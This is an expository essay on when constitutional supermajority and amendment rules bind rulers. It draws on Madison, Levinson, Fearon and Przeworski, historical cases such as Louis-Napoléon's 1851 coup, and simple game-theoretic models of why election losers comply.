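# Self-enforcing constitutions and the distributed power behind supermajority rules

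## What it means for a supermajority rule to bind

A constitution is the set of basic rules that establish a state's offices, determine how people come to hold them and for how long, and limit what office-holders may do. Nearly every constitution also contains an amendment rule, the procedure for changing the constitution, and drafters usually make it harder to meet than the procedure for passing an ordinary law. They often require a supermajority, which is more than a simple majority, such as two-thirds of a legislature. Lawyers call a law entrenched if it is harder to change than ordinary law.

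Michael Gilbert's *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (2017) finds entrenched rules in city charters, company articles and church constitutions, as well as in national constitutions. Florida law, for example, requires by default that two-thirds of the voting interests approve any change to a homeowners' association's governing documents. If the association ignores that rule, a member can sue in a court backed by the police. A national government that ignores its constitution faces no such higher authority, because the courts and the police belong to the same state. Political scientists and economists therefore ask whether a constitution is self-enforcing, meaning that every actor able to overturn it prefers to obey it, given what the others would do.

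Suppose a legislature has 300 seats and its constitution can be changed only by a two-thirds vote of all members. An amendment needs 200 votes to pass, so it fails if 101 members refuse to vote for it, since at most 199 votes remain. Those 101 are the blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal stops a change. In general, a body of *n* members with a threshold of *q* votes has a blocking minority of *n* − *q* + 1. Under simple majority, the same legislature would need 151 votes to pass an amendment and 150 to block it, so under the two-thirds rule supporters need 49 more votes and opponents need 49 fewer.

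Amending the United States Constitution requires supermajorities at two stages. Under Article V, two-thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment, which means 67 of 100 senators and 290 of 435 representatives, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Article V*. Three-quarters of the states, 38 of 50, must then ratify it, so any thirteen states can block it. Two-thirds of the state legislatures can instead call for a convention to propose amendments, but none of the 27 amendments so far came about that way. The president has no constitutional part in the process, and the Archivist of the United States, who certifies the result, commands no troops. According to the National Archives' *Constitutional Amendment Process*, the Archivist certifies an amendment after staff check that the states' documents appear legally sufficient and carry an authenticating signature.

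### When a rule binds

A rule binds an actor who wants to break it and could try to, but obeys it anyway. Suppose a president has served the two terms the constitution allows, wants a third, and has some means of staying, such as loyal generals or a compliant court. Lifting the limit takes the votes of 200 of the 300 legislators, and only 190 will vote for it. If the president then leaves office on the appointed day, the rule has bound. It would not have bound a president who wanted to retire, because that president would have left anyway. Nor does it bind a backbencher whose amendment fails with six votes, because the backbencher has no way to defy the threshold.

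Gilbert makes a similar distinction about the US Civil Rights Act, which Congress could legally repeal as easily as it could rename a federal building. He argues that if legislators have never changed their minds about the Act, nothing entrenches it. If they have changed their minds but something such as political pressure or the threat of litigation stops them from acting, the Act is informally entrenched.

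In India, a supermajority rule probably bound the government in 2026. In April, a constitutional amendment tied to an enlargement of the Lok Sabha, the lower house, failed there because it fell short of the required majority. The government directs the country's police and army, but it accepted the defeat. It withdrew the package and on 30 November introduced three revised bills in its place, as Verma (2026) recounts in *Constitution amendment bills that got a second chance*. Business Standard's *When Parliament said no* lists similar defeats from 1955 onwards. However, an outsider cannot see whether ministers ever considered another course. This is the usual difficulty in telling whether a rule binds, because two of the three parts of binding, the wish and the opportunity, leave few traces when the actor refrains.

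It is hardest to tell whether a supermajority rule binds when nobody has tried to override it. Suppose two countries protect the same clause with the same two-thirds rule, and neither rule is challenged for fifty years. In one country, any president who tried to override the rule would have met refusal on all sides, while in the other, the first president to try would have succeeded. The two historical records are identical, so we can't learn from them whether the rule binds. Deterrence adds to the problem, because people may stop wanting, or at least stop proposing, what they think they cannot get. Richard Albert, in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* (2022), reports the legal scholar Vicki Jackson's view that believing the US constitution is unamendable risks making it so.

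A low success rate is also poor evidence that a supermajority rule binds. Of roughly 12,000 attempts to amend the US constitution, Albert counts 27 successes, or about one in 440. Most of the failures came from people who, like a backbencher, had a proposal but no means of imposing it. The success rate has also changed a good deal while the thresholds stayed the same. About a century ago the country adopted four amendments in under a decade, and some members of Congress thought Article V so lax that they introduced an amendment to tighten it.

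### Three ways past a threshold

An actor who dislikes the outcome under a supermajority rule can win the required votes, evade the procedure or ignore the result. The threshold matters only for the first option.

Winning the votes means meeting the threshold through persuasion, bargaining or a new election. In 1970 India's government tried to abolish the privy purses, the payments it owed to former princes. The bill passed the Lok Sabha but fell one vote short of two-thirds in the upper house, with 149 of the 224 members present and voting in favour. A revised bill passed in 1971. The size of the threshold matters when a leader takes this route. In the 300-seat chamber, a leader with 160 dependable supporters can do anything that takes a simple majority, but must find 40 more votes to amend the constitution. If the leader offers money, offices or policy favours for those votes, the threshold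 determines how many members must receive them.

Officials can evade the procedure without changing the required number, either by changing what they count or by not counting at all. One method is to reinterpret the rule. The Ethiopian constitution requires all State Councils, the regional legislatures, to approve amendments to some provisions. Late in 2026 the two federal houses approved an amendment although the council of one region, Tigray, was not operating and had taken no part. As allAfrica's *Govt Approves Constitutional Amendment* reports, an eleven-member constitutional advisory council had read "all State Councils" to mean those that were functioning, and the upper house adopted that reading unanimously. The reading has some merit, since under the strict one a region without a working council would hold a veto that nobody could lift. But people with worse reasons can use the same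 method. If the leaders of the 300-seat chamber rule that 60 opposition members do not lawfully hold their seats, two-thirds of the remaining 240 is 160, so the leader with 160 supporters can pass an amendment.

Officials can also reinterpret a clause they would otherwise have to amend. Article 96 of Japan's constitution requires amendments to win two-thirds of each house of the Diet, the country's parliament, and then a majority in a referendum, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Politics of Revision*. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe could not count on changing Article 9, which renounces war, through that procedure. He instead set about changing the government's interpretation of the clause, which required no vote under Article 96. Since 1972, the government had read Article 9 as ruling out the use of force to defend an ally.

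The other method is to use a substitute procedure. In October 1962 President Charles de Gaulle wanted French voters to elect the president directly, but the regular amendment procedure went through Parliament. He instead submitted a bill directly to a referendum under Article 11 of the constitution (his letter of 2 October is in the record of the Assemblée nationale, 1962). Gaston Monnerville, then president of the Senate, called this a deliberate violation and suggested that de Gaulle wanted to avoid Parliament, perhaps because he thought it would reject the text. Voters approved the change later that month.

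The best count of evasion concerns presidential term limits. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Mila Versteeg and colleagues followed 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their term tried to stay in power. They call every such attempt "evasion", including amendments passed by the proper procedure, which here would count as winning the votes. Two-thirds of the attempts involved amendment. Forty-four per cent involved other methods (some presidents used more than one): presidents wrote a new constitution and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted, got a court to rule that the limit didn't apply, installed a successor they hoped to control, or postponed the election.

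Amendment failed in 40 per cent of the attempts, the court route failed once, and the new-constitution route never failed. These figures don't rank the routes by ease, because presidents choose the route that suits their circumstances, and a president who already controls the courts will naturally go to court. They do show that a threshold can have a good record of stopping amendments while presidents often get around it by other routes. Even on the amendment route, the vote count seldom fully explained the outcome, and Versteeg and colleagues trace most of the failures to widespread popular resistance.

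The line between evasion and ordinary legal development is disputed. Albert describes how constitutional change in the United States has shifted from Article V to judges, major statutes and presidential practice. Some lawyers regard this as usurpation, and others as the only way to keep an old text usable. Either way, the requirement that 38 states ratify an amendment has no effect on a change that is never submitted to them.

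Ignoring the result means losing the vote and going ahead anyway. None of the presidents in the term-limit survey did so openly, although an earlier study found nine cases between 1870 and 1993. The survey covered only incumbents and their term limits, not coups by other people.

The 1848 constitution of the French Second Republic barred the president from immediate re-election and was very hard to revise. Revision required three successive votes a month apart, each with at least 500 members voting and three-quarters of them in favour, followed by the election of a special assembly. President Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte wanted to stay in office, and more than 1.6 million people, one in six adult Frenchmen, signed petitions for revision, according to Palacios Cerezales (2020), *France Speaks! Petitioning for Louis-Napoleon in 1851*. On 19 July 1851 the Assembly voted 446 to 278 for revision (Palacios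 Cerezales gives 270 against). That was 97 short of 543, three-quarters of the 724 votes cast. As Karl Marx noted in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Napoleon*, the republicans held more than a quarter of the votes, so they could block revision by themselves.

The threshold worked as its drafters intended, blocking a majority of more than 60 per cent. Anceau (2009) writes in *Le coup d'État du 2 décembre 1851* that in early August the president for the first time did not reject the idea of using force. On 20 August the plotters settled on a coup, and on 2 December they carried it out. The president dissolved the Assembly, and some seven million voters then ratified what he had done. A higher threshold would not have helped and may even have done harm, since Anceau thinks Louis-Napoléon had expected the Assembly to pass the revision, and he turned to force only after the legal route had closed.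 One case cannot establish that high thresholds provoke coups, but this one shows that raising a threshold makes only the first of the three ways past it harder.

### Four ideas for explaining obedience

Formal power is the power the law assigns, while actual power comes from force, money, numbers or organisation. The owner of a small restaurant has the formal power to dismiss the cook, but if nobody else can run the kitchen, the cook has the actual power to get the holidays they ask for. In 1851 the French constitution gave the Assembly formal power over the president by making it high treason for him to obstruct its meetings. But the president, Louis-Napoléon, had the army, whose soldiers despised parliamentarians, and generals of his own choosing in command around Paris.

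An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone, given what everyone else is doing. Drivers in France keep to the right, and each has good reason to do so as long as the others do, even without a police officer at every corner. An equilibrium need not be good or popular, and more than one may be possible. British drivers, for example, keep to the left. A self-enforcing constitution is an equilibrium in which obedience is each powerful actor's best course because of how the others would respond to disobedience.

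In a coordination problem, people gain by acting together, but each acts only if they expect enough others to. Twelve warehouse employees all resent unpaid overtime. The manager can replace one or two who refuse to work it, but not eight. If each employee expects the others to refuse, all refuse and the overtime ends, but if each expects to be the only one refusing, all stay late, though they resent it just as much. French deputies had a similar difficulty in the autumn of 1851. A proposal to let the Assembly's president call on troops without going through the war minister failed when the left deserted it. Some deputies on the left suspected that the conservative majority was itself conspiring against the Republic.

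A commitment problem arises when nobody believes a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it. Suppose a homeowner promises to pay a roofer as soon as the roof is finished. By then the roofer can hardly take the tiles back, and the homeowner would be better off keeping the money. A roofer who foresees this declines the job unless some arrangement, such as payment in stages, reduces the gain from cheating. Presidents who promise to leave at the end of their term are in the homeowner's position. Constitutions are often proposed as the remedy. Gilbert lists credible commitment among the standard arguments for entrenchment, with the example of a society that uses it to prevent a popular but ruinous seizure of property. This remedy assumes that people will obey the entrenched rule when the time comes, but those who promise to respect a supermajority threshold may also gain later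 by breaking that promise.

Gilbert asks what could lead kings, presidents and judges to comply with entrenched laws they oppose, and recalls that James Madison had dismissed written limits as "parchment barriers". He leaves the question open and assumes compliance, because his subject is how amendment works when people do comply. Theorists who take up the question often write the answer as an inequality between the value of obeying and the value of trying to override. The president in the earlier example, with 190 votes out of 300, might also have the loyalty of the generals. The law lets the 110 legislators who voted no block the measure, but they would lose a contest of force. Why would a president strong enough to ignore the count accept it?

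## The parchment-barriers problem

Thomas Hobbes doubted that any law could bind a sovereign. In *Leviathan* (1651), he reasoned that a ruler who can make and repeal laws can repeal any law that troubles him, so a ruler who answers only to himself is not really constrained. In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson calls this logic simple and still compelling, though far from conclusive.

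A supermajority rule is open to the same doubt, even though it denies the legal power of repeal to any group with fewer votes than the threshold. In the 300-seat chamber, 160 members can repeal an ordinary law, but they cannot lawfully repeal the two-thirds rule. If they announce that 160 votes are now enough, however, and the police and civil service go along with them, they have repealed the rule in practice.

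### Written limits in the American states

James Madison, who helped draft the United States Constitution, had watched most American states rely on written limits to keep the legislature, the executive and the courts within their powers. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the Constitution, he called such limits "parchment barriers" and used two states to argue that they had failed.

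Virginia's constitution declared the three departments separate, but the executive and the judges depended on the legislature for their livelihood, and some of them for their posts. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, complained that the legislature had often decided cases that belonged to the courts and was making a habit of directing the executive. He thought resistance was unlikely and would be useless, because the legislature could pass its decisions as statutes, which the other branches had to follow. Pennsylvania's constitution provided for a council of censors to check whether officials obeyed it. The council met in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, violated the right to jury trial and altered judges' salaries that the constitution fixed. The executive had also breached the constitution, but Madison attributed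 most of its breaches to the war or to the legislature's wishes.

Madison chose these cases to win an argument, and neither source counts the times a legislature wanted to overstep but held back. The cases do show that a clear text was not enough to prevent overstepping. Madison expected the legislature to be the main offender because it had the most actual power. It controlled the money, could claim to speak for the people, and had powers so broad that it could disguise an encroachment as ordinary business.

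In a letter to Thomas Jefferson of 17 October 1788, Madison traced the problem further back, to the voters behind the legislature. He favoured adding a bill of rights to the Constitution but did not think it important, partly because majorities in every state had repeatedly violated their state's bill of rights. Virginia's explicitly protected freedom of conscience, but he believed the legislature would have set up an official religion anyway if its majority had found most of the people in favour. He thought it would still do so if most Virginians belonged to one sect, despite a further legal obstacle enacted since.

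Madison explained that "wherever the real power in a Government lies, there is the danger of oppression." Under a king, the nation is stronger than the ruler, and a charter of rights helps people see when they should unite against him. In a republic, the majority has both the votes and the physical force, so a minority whose rights it violates has nobody stronger to call on. A minority protected by a supermajority rule is in the same position. When 101 legislators block an amendment that 199 want, and the country divides the same way, the 101 are relying on a text that the stronger side would like to set aside. The rule is more likely to hold if a president tries to override it against the wishes of most of the country, because the majority then supports the rule.

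Madison saw two uses for a bill of rights even in a republic. Its principles might gradually become part of national sentiment and restrain people's interests and passions, and citizens could appeal to it if their rulers acted against them. But he warned against absolute prohibitions in doubtful cases. If a rebellion frightened the public, he wrote, no text would stop the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention. Repeated violations in emergencies would then weaken the rule in ordinary times. The same reasoning counts against a supermajority threshold so high that it blocks changes nearly everyone thinks urgent.

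### Rival officials as guards

In *The Federalist 51*, published five days after the essay on parchment barriers, Madison proposed to remedy the problem by giving the people who run each department of government "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist encroachment by the others. A court that can annul statutes has the means, but its judges have a strong motive not to use them if the legislature sets their pay each year. Madison therefore wanted each department to have as little say as possible in choosing the others' members or setting their pay. He made an exception for the appointment of judges, reasoning that permanent tenure would soon end any sense of dependence on those who appointed them.

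He also wanted to divide the legislature, the strongest department, into two houses with different modes of election, and to strengthen the executive. He feared that a president with an absolute veto, the obvious defense, would lack the firmness to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. He suggested linking the president with the weaker house of the legislature, so that its members would help defend the presidency. The Constitution's qualified veto works in roughly this way. Congress can override it only with two-thirds of each house, so a president can sustain it with the support of just over a third of the Senate. The president sides with that minority and has a reason to protect its power to block.

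Madison relied on the size of the country to guard against an oppressive majority. A large republic would contain so many interests and religious sects that a majority could seldom agree on a plan to oppress anyone. He rejected a hereditary ruler independent of society as a safeguard because such a ruler might side with the majority or turn against everyone.

Levinson argues that this scheme must meet two conditions. The first is incentive compatibility, meaning that the people the constitution gives power to have an interest in respecting its rules. The second is institutional stability, meaning that the arrangements giving them power last even when powerful people want to change them. He thinks Madison failed to show that either condition would hold.

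Officials' incentives need not lead them to defend the power of the body they sit in. Legislators usually get ahead by delivering policies to their constituents, and often the best way to do that is to hand power to a president who agrees with them. The constitutional scholar Louis Michael Seidman, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2012, gives the example of a Democratic member of Congress who favours delegating power to President Obama because she supports his policies. In the 300-seat chamber, the president with 190 votes might propose to treat 190 as enough. Madison's scheme depends on some of those 190 members objecting on the chamber's behalf, but they voted for the amendment and may well want it to pass.

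### The structure is parchment too

Levinson's larger objection concerns stability and extends Madison's own premise. Madison held that a written right fails when a majority is strong enough to violate it and wants to, so he relied on procedures and offices to protect rights indirectly. But the constitution creates those procedures and offices in writing too. A majority that can ignore the right to jury trial can also ignore the election rules for the Senate, or move the Senate's powers to a body it controls. So if writing alone cannot protect a right, it cannot protect the structure meant to protect that right.

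An amendment rule is part of that structure. Levinson points out that Americans can change their constitution through Article V, but that a new political consensus could also treat Article V as outdated and ignore it. Like Gilbert, he separates legal entrenchment from the informal kind, and he argues that legal entrenchment is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a rule hard to change in practice. Congress could repeal Social Security, the American public pension, by ordinary statute, but the program's beneficiaries make repeal very difficult. A clause protected by a two-thirds rule may have no comparable defenders.

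Many lawyers would reply that courts enforce the structure, but this doesn't explain why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels," as Matthew Stephenson, quoted by Levinson, puts it. After losing the elections of 1800, the American Federalist Party tried to keep its influence through the federal judiciary. Jefferson's Republicans repealed the Judiciary Act of 1801, began impeaching Federalist judges and intimidated the Supreme Court into submission. Adding another enforcer raises the same question. The police need a reason to carry out court orders against the government, and whoever disciplines the police needs a reason to do that.

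Levinson finds the same gap in modern social science. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the extension of the vote in nineteenth-century Britain as the solution to a commitment problem. The elite wanted to head off a revolution, but nobody would have believed its promises to redistribute wealth once the threat had passed. Giving poorer people the vote made the promise credible. Levinson asks why the elite could not take back the vote as easily as the money, since people too weak to enforce a promise of redistribution might also be too weak to defend their right to vote.

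### What makes a rule hard to change

Levinson thinks the gap can be at least partly filled. He brings together several mechanisms that can make a political arrangement hard to change even when it frustrates powerful people. One is coordination, since a shared procedure spares everyone a fight over how to decide.

Reciprocity can also sustain constitutional limits. Suppose two parties expect to alternate in government. Each could gain by packing the courts with loyalists while in office, but each expects the other to do the same after the next election. Each may therefore hold back for as long as the other does. This requires that they care enough about the future, gain enough from mutual restraint, be able to recognise a breach and expect to go on dealing with each other indefinitely. A party that expects never to lose power again has no reason to fear retaliation. Seidman applies the idea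 to term limits, arguing that Democratic presidents leave on time partly because they fear that Republican presidents would otherwise stay on too.

People also invest in the rules they live under. Parties organise around a federal system or a particular way of electing legislators, and advocacy groups hire lawyers and learn how to win in court. Much of that effort would be wasted under different rules, so these groups resist change. Levinson expects their resistance to grow as the rules get older.

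Some rules create their own supporters. The American tax deduction for mortgage interest produced a large group of homeowners and lenders who defend it, and people who have gained the vote are unlikely to vote to give it up. Levinson notes that this last effect works only within a democracy and does not entrench democracy itself. A ruler who stops holding elections does not need voters' permission to disenfranchise them. Incumbents can also use the mechanism to their advantage. By one account, James Michael Curley, four times mayor of Boston, used inflammatory rhetoric and redistribution to encourage his wealthier opponents to leave the city, making the electorate friendlier to him.

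Habit works alongside these interests. People get used to an arrangement until the alternatives seem undesirable or don't occur to them. Madison relied on this when he opposed Jefferson's idea of frequent constitutional conventions, arguing that repeated appeals to the people would deprive the government of the veneration that comes with time.

These mechanisms explain how a rule could survive powerful opponents, but not when it will. Levinson acknowledges that social scientists have nothing like a comprehensive theory of when institutions hold.

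Seidman accepts most of this but argues that if reciprocity, investment and habit keep politics orderly, they would do so without a constitution. In his view, Levinson meant to show how constitutional obligation works but showed that it is unnecessary. This seems right about order in general but less convincing about a particular threshold. Reciprocity requires each side to know what counts as a breach, and the parties' interests give them no reason to choose 200 votes over 190 or 210. Somebody has to write the number down before anyone can catch a leader falling short of it, and the text can record it without having any force of its own.

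### Why procedures may outlast policies

Interests and habits can protect policies, such as pensions, as well as procedures, so Levinson still needs a reason to expect procedures to last longer. He assumes that people care about procedures mainly for the results they produce. A policy's winners and losers are fairly predictable, but a procedure will produce many decisions over many years, and nobody can be sure in advance who will benefit from most of them. People who lose one decision can therefore expect to win others, and they have no clear reason to think a different procedure would serve them better.

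Levinson's example is a university faculty split into hostile camps that cannot agree on any appointment. They may still agree to obey an appointments committee, because the alternative is permanent deadlock and each camp expects the committee to choose some of its favourites. Over time the camps put their energy into getting seats on the committee, and the people it appoints tend to support it. Levinson claims only that this gives the usual belief in durable institutions "some plausibility". A faculty could get a similar benefit by voting on a whole slate of appointments, if it could agree on one.

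A two-thirds rule for amendments fits his account well in quiet times, because a legislator in today's majority may need the blocking minority's protection after the next election and can't predict which amendments will come up in twenty years. A term limit is also part of the structure of government, but its effect on a president about to reach it is certain, immediate and personal. Levinson says that when people care about a procedure for its own sake, we should treat it as a substantive outcome for the purposes of his argument. By that standard, a term limit loses the advantage of a procedure just when somebody most wants to break it. Any other rule loses that advantage too, once one side can see that it will always lose under the rule or could always win without it.

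### How far duty explains obedience

All of these explanations except habit rest on self-interest. Josh Chafetz, in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, replies that Levinson leaves out political morality. Drawing on an Aristotelian tradition that influenced the framers of the US Constitution, he argues that people obey constitutional limits partly because they feel morally obliged to be ruled by the community's judgment of the public good. In his view, this explains some constitutional commitment, alongside Levinson's mechanisms.

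The addition is plausible. Madison similarly hoped that the principles in a bill of rights would become part of national sentiment, though he had also seen Virginians violate their own whenever it ran against popular feeling. But it is hard to tell duty from interest by watching what people do, because a president who leaves office out of conviction acts the same way as one who leaves for fear of the consequences.

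Levinson had raised his own doubts in the original article. Most laws back moral obligation with penalties, which suggests that lawmakers do not trust duty alone. Even conscientious people may rank another goal above obeying the law. Abraham Lincoln put saving the Union ahead of the constitutional limits on his office, and many people still think he was right. Duty is therefore least reliable when a leader sincerely believes the country's survival depends on breaking the rule.

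A supermajority rule raises a further problem for Chafetz's explanation, because people can disagree about what counts as the community's judgment. A French deputy in 1851 could regard the three-quarters rule as the nation's considered judgment, or could see a minority defying that judgment. A sense of duty to the community supports the threshold only if people also believe that the threshold expresses the community's judgment. If they do, a sense of duty among ordinary citizens and officials can matter a good deal, since an ambitious leader needs their cooperation even if his own conscience doesn't restrain him.

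### Evidence on written rights

If written limits did much on their own to restrain governments, those whose constitutions promise more rights should behave better than similar governments whose constitutions promise fewer. Levinson cites the legal scholar David Law, who surveyed the studies and found that together they do not show a strong correlation between formal constitutional rules and what governments do, let alone a causal link.

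In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), Law and Mila Versteeg compared the rights promised in constitutions around the world with existing measures of how governments treated people over about three decades. They call a constitution strong if it promises many rights and the government respects them, and a sham if it promises many and the government respects few. Under modest constitutions, governments deliver more than the text promises. Weak constitutions promise little, and their governments deliver little. The comparison cannot show whether governments would have behaved worse without the text.

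Adam Chilton and Versteeg examined that causal question in *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), using cross-country statistics, survey experiments and case studies. They found that adding a right to a constitution does not by itself ensure that governments respect it. The rights associated with better practice were mostly those that people exercise through organisations, such as the rights to form political parties, join unions and practise a religion. They found no comparable benefit for individual rights such as free speech and freedom from torture. They argue that a union or church already has members, money and leaders, and can make a violation damaging for the government, while victims of torture are often isolated from one another. Some of the causation may run the other way, because countries with powerful unions are more likely to write union rights into their constitutions.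 Chilton and Versteeg also think that even well-organised groups can often only slow down a government that is determined to repress them.

Neither study looked at voting thresholds, but a threshold, like a right, gives a legal power to people who may have to defend it. If the 101 members of a blocking minority belong to one party with local branches and its own newspapers, their position is much like a union's. If they come from nine small parties that happened to vote the same way, each may be waiting for another to object first.

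Raising the threshold lets a smaller group block a measure. In the 300-seat chamber, a three-quarters rule requires 225 votes, so 76 members can block, compared with 101 under a two-thirds rule. But the smaller group has fewer people to defend its veto and may face a larger majority. If actual power followed numbers, as Madison assumed, a higher threshold would extend legal protection to groups less able to enforce it. Numbers are only one source of power, though, and Levinson notes that minorities with superior wealth, arms or organisation have probably ruled for most of history.

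## Self-enforcement as a comparison of payoffs

Suppose a party has just lost an election but has allies in the army. It can accept the result and prepare for the next election, or it can fight. Political scientists compare what the party could expect from each choice. The compliance condition is that obeying the rules is worth at least as much as trying to override them, after subtracting the losses from the attempt. In a self-enforcing constitution, this condition holds for every actor able to overturn the rules.

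Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) name two such actors in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*: an incumbent who might refuse to accept an electoral defeat, and a group that might take power by force. The condition need not hold for people who would like to overturn the constitution but cannot. It can stop holding without any change to the constitution's text. If a general's fellow officers would have resisted his coup last year but would not today, the constitution may no longer be self-enforcing.

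### Popular, old and court-enforced constitutions

A popular constitution may not be self-enforcing. Even if nine in ten citizens approve of it, a general who can take the capital with two brigades has little to fear unless they act to defend it. Conversely, two parties may both dislike a constitution and still obey it because each expects to do worse in a fight. Grossman's *Constitution or Conflict?* (2002) treats a self-enforcing constitution as an alternative to civil conflict for settling disputes between groups.

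Age is a poor guide too, because either the text or the balance of power behind it can outlast the other. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, give an example of each. Chile's 1980 constitution, which the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned, survived the country's return to democracy, although with significant amendments. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, under a regime they describe as consistently authoritarian.

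Courts alone cannot enforce a constitution, because a government will not hold itself to a promise it wants to break (Leeson and Suarez, *An economic analysis of Magna Carta*, 2016). Mittal and Weingast (2010) argue in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court* that the US Supreme Court still contributes to self-enforcement by helping citizens recognise when an official has broken the rules and by protecting things people would otherwise fear losing. But they think it can do this only because it usually follows public opinion. When it did not, in the late 1860s and the mid-1930s, the public retaliated.

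### Why election losers accept defeat

The political scientist Adam Przeworski introduced the idea of self-enforcing democracy in 1991. He wanted to show that parties could hand over power out of self-interest, without a moral commitment to democracy. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, he isolates the logic by replacing the election with a coin toss. A party that loses the toss might do better in the short run by rebelling. But if it has a good enough chance of winning later tosses, and winning is worth enough, it does better in the long run by waiting. Similarly, the winner would gain in the short run by never tossing the coin again, but it might provoke violent resistance.

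Suppose that holding power for one term is worth 10 to either of two parties, and being out of power is worth nothing. Both parties have a discount factor of 0.9, so a benefit one term away is worth nine-tenths as much as the same benefit now. Holding power forever is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + ..., or 100. The party that has just lost gets nothing this term. If it has a 0.4 chance of winning each later election, each later term is worth 4 to it on average before discounting. Complying is therefore worth a discounted total of 36.

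If the party fights, it wins permanent power with probability *w* and otherwise gets nothing. Either way it pays a cost *C*, which covers such things as deaths, prison and ruined property, and which depends heavily on how many other people resist together. Fighting is therefore worth 100*w* − *C*, and the party complies when

100*w* − *C* ≤ 36.

If *C* is 30, the party complies as long as its chance of winning a fight is no more than 0.66. If *C* is 5, it complies only up to 0.41, barely above its chance of winning an election. For a party that expects to win just one election in ten, complying is worth only 9, so even when *C* is 30 it fights once its chance of success passes 0.39.

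The party that has just won must also prefer to keep holding elections. It has 10 this term and a 0.6 chance of winning each later election, so complying is worth 64. If a fight costs 30, the winner would cancel elections only if its chance of winning the fight were above 0.94. Since one side's victory is the other's defeat, both parties comply when the loser's chance of winning a fight is between 0.06 and 0.66. If a fight costs 5, that range narrows to 0.31–0.41. These figures assume that both parties estimate the odds correctly. A loser that believes its chance is 0.7 will fight even if the true figure is 0.3.

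Fearon (2006), in a draft of *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, generalises Przeworski's argument. He values the parties' prospects before the election as well as after it, and assumes that a fight destroys a share *α* of the prize. If a party's chance of winning a fight is *q*, elections can survive when its chance of winning them lies between (1 − *α*)*q* and (1 − *α*)*q* + *α*. A party's chance of winning elections must therefore be close to its chance of winning a fight, but the gap can be larger when fighting is more destructive. For example, a party of the rich that controls the army might win a fight nine times out of ten. If fighting destroys 30 per cent of the prize, elections survive only if the rich win at least 63 per cent of them. If it destroys 80 per cent, the rich need to win only 18 per cent.

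### What elections add

Fearon does not think this argument explains elections, which he finds strangely elaborate if their only purpose is to let parties take turns. The parties could instead toss a coin weighted to match their military strength, he argues, which would suit them better than letting voters set the odds. If they can divide the benefits of power and dislike risk, both would prefer a fixed division without a contest. Przeworski later replied that nobody can write a contract covering every decision a government will face, so the parties agree on what they can and take turns deciding the rest.

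His own model has a ruler who receives a fixed sum each period, gives some of it to the citizens and keeps the rest. Citizens can depose the ruler if enough of them protest, but protesting is costly. A ruler who takes everything gets the full sum once and then loses office. Suppose the sum is 10 and the discount factor is again 0.9. The citizens can then demand at most 9. This leaves the ruler 1 per period, which over time is worth 10, the same as taking everything now. If the citizens demanded more, the ruler would do better to take everything. Each citizen must also receive enough to make protesting worthwhile, so the worst-off have little reason to defend the arrangement.

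In a large country, people know how the government has treated them but not how it has treated everyone else. They can't easily tell whether the ruler has broken the bargain or whether others are angry enough to act. Fearon argues that regular elections solve this. Everyone can see whether an election took place on the due date, and the result reveals how many people are dissatisfied. A losing ruler who expects to be overthrown for staying will leave, so people have to rebel only if the ruler stays.

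The number of votes a ruler needs is part of the same set of expectations. In Fearon's model, citizens can do equally well on average under unanimity or simple majority, provided everyone treats falling short of the required vote as the signal to rebel. A two-thirds rule could work the same way. But the model also has an equilibrium in which everyone expects everyone else to stay home, and the ruler takes everything. Both equilibria arise from the same payoffs, so knowing the payoffs is not enough to tell whether a rule will bind.

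The published version, Fearon (2011), *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, considers a ruling faction that controls the army and loses an election. The faction may prefer to fight, and may not believe the winners' promises to compensate it for leaving. A party system in which today's losers may win in the future can restore compliance, but it weakens voters' control over politicians. Fearon also considers subtle electoral fraud, which can weaken the threat of rebellion because people may disagree about whether the ruler has cheated.

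### How a supermajority rule changes the sums

Institutions can protect a faction that cannot be paid off. Alberts and colleagues argue that many successful transitions to democracy relied on countermajoritarian features, which are rules that stop an elected majority from getting its way. Examples include an upper chamber that represents regions and an electoral map that favours the old elite. *When Should the Majority Rule?* lists supermajority rules for ordinary laws and constitutional amendments among these features. Alberts and colleagues think the features work by making each group better off inside the bargain than outside it, while each side can still punish the other for breaking it.

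Mittal and Weingast argue that a constitution must lower the stakes of politics by protecting what matters most to those able to disrupt democracy. They call this the limit condition. They cite Spain in 1936 and Chile in 1973 as cases where high stakes led to coups.

Suppose a two-thirds rule lets the party out of power protect benefits worth 2 per term, leaving 8 for the winner. The loser now gets 2 this term and an average of 4.4 in each later term, from a 0.4 chance of 8 and a 0.6 chance of 2. Complying is therefore worth 41.6 instead of 36. The table shows how this changes the range of odds in which each party obeys.

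| Winner's and loser's benefits per term | Cost of fighting | Loser obeys if its chance in a fight is at most | Winner obeys if the loser's chance is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 30 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 8 and 2 | 30 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 10 and 0 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 8 and 2 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

If fighting costs 30, the rule changes the loser's decision only when the chance of winning the fight is between 0.66 and 0.72. Below that range the loser would obey without the rule, and above it the loser fights despite the rule. The rule helps a permanent minority much more. For the party that wins one election in ten, it raises the break-even chance from 0.39 to 0.55.

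The right-hand column shows that whatever the rule gives the loser, it takes from the winner, who becomes more willing to override it. In this example, the range in which both obey shifts but doesn't widen. A threshold therefore helps when the main danger is the party out of power, but it can do harm when the main danger is a government that already controls the army and resents the veto.

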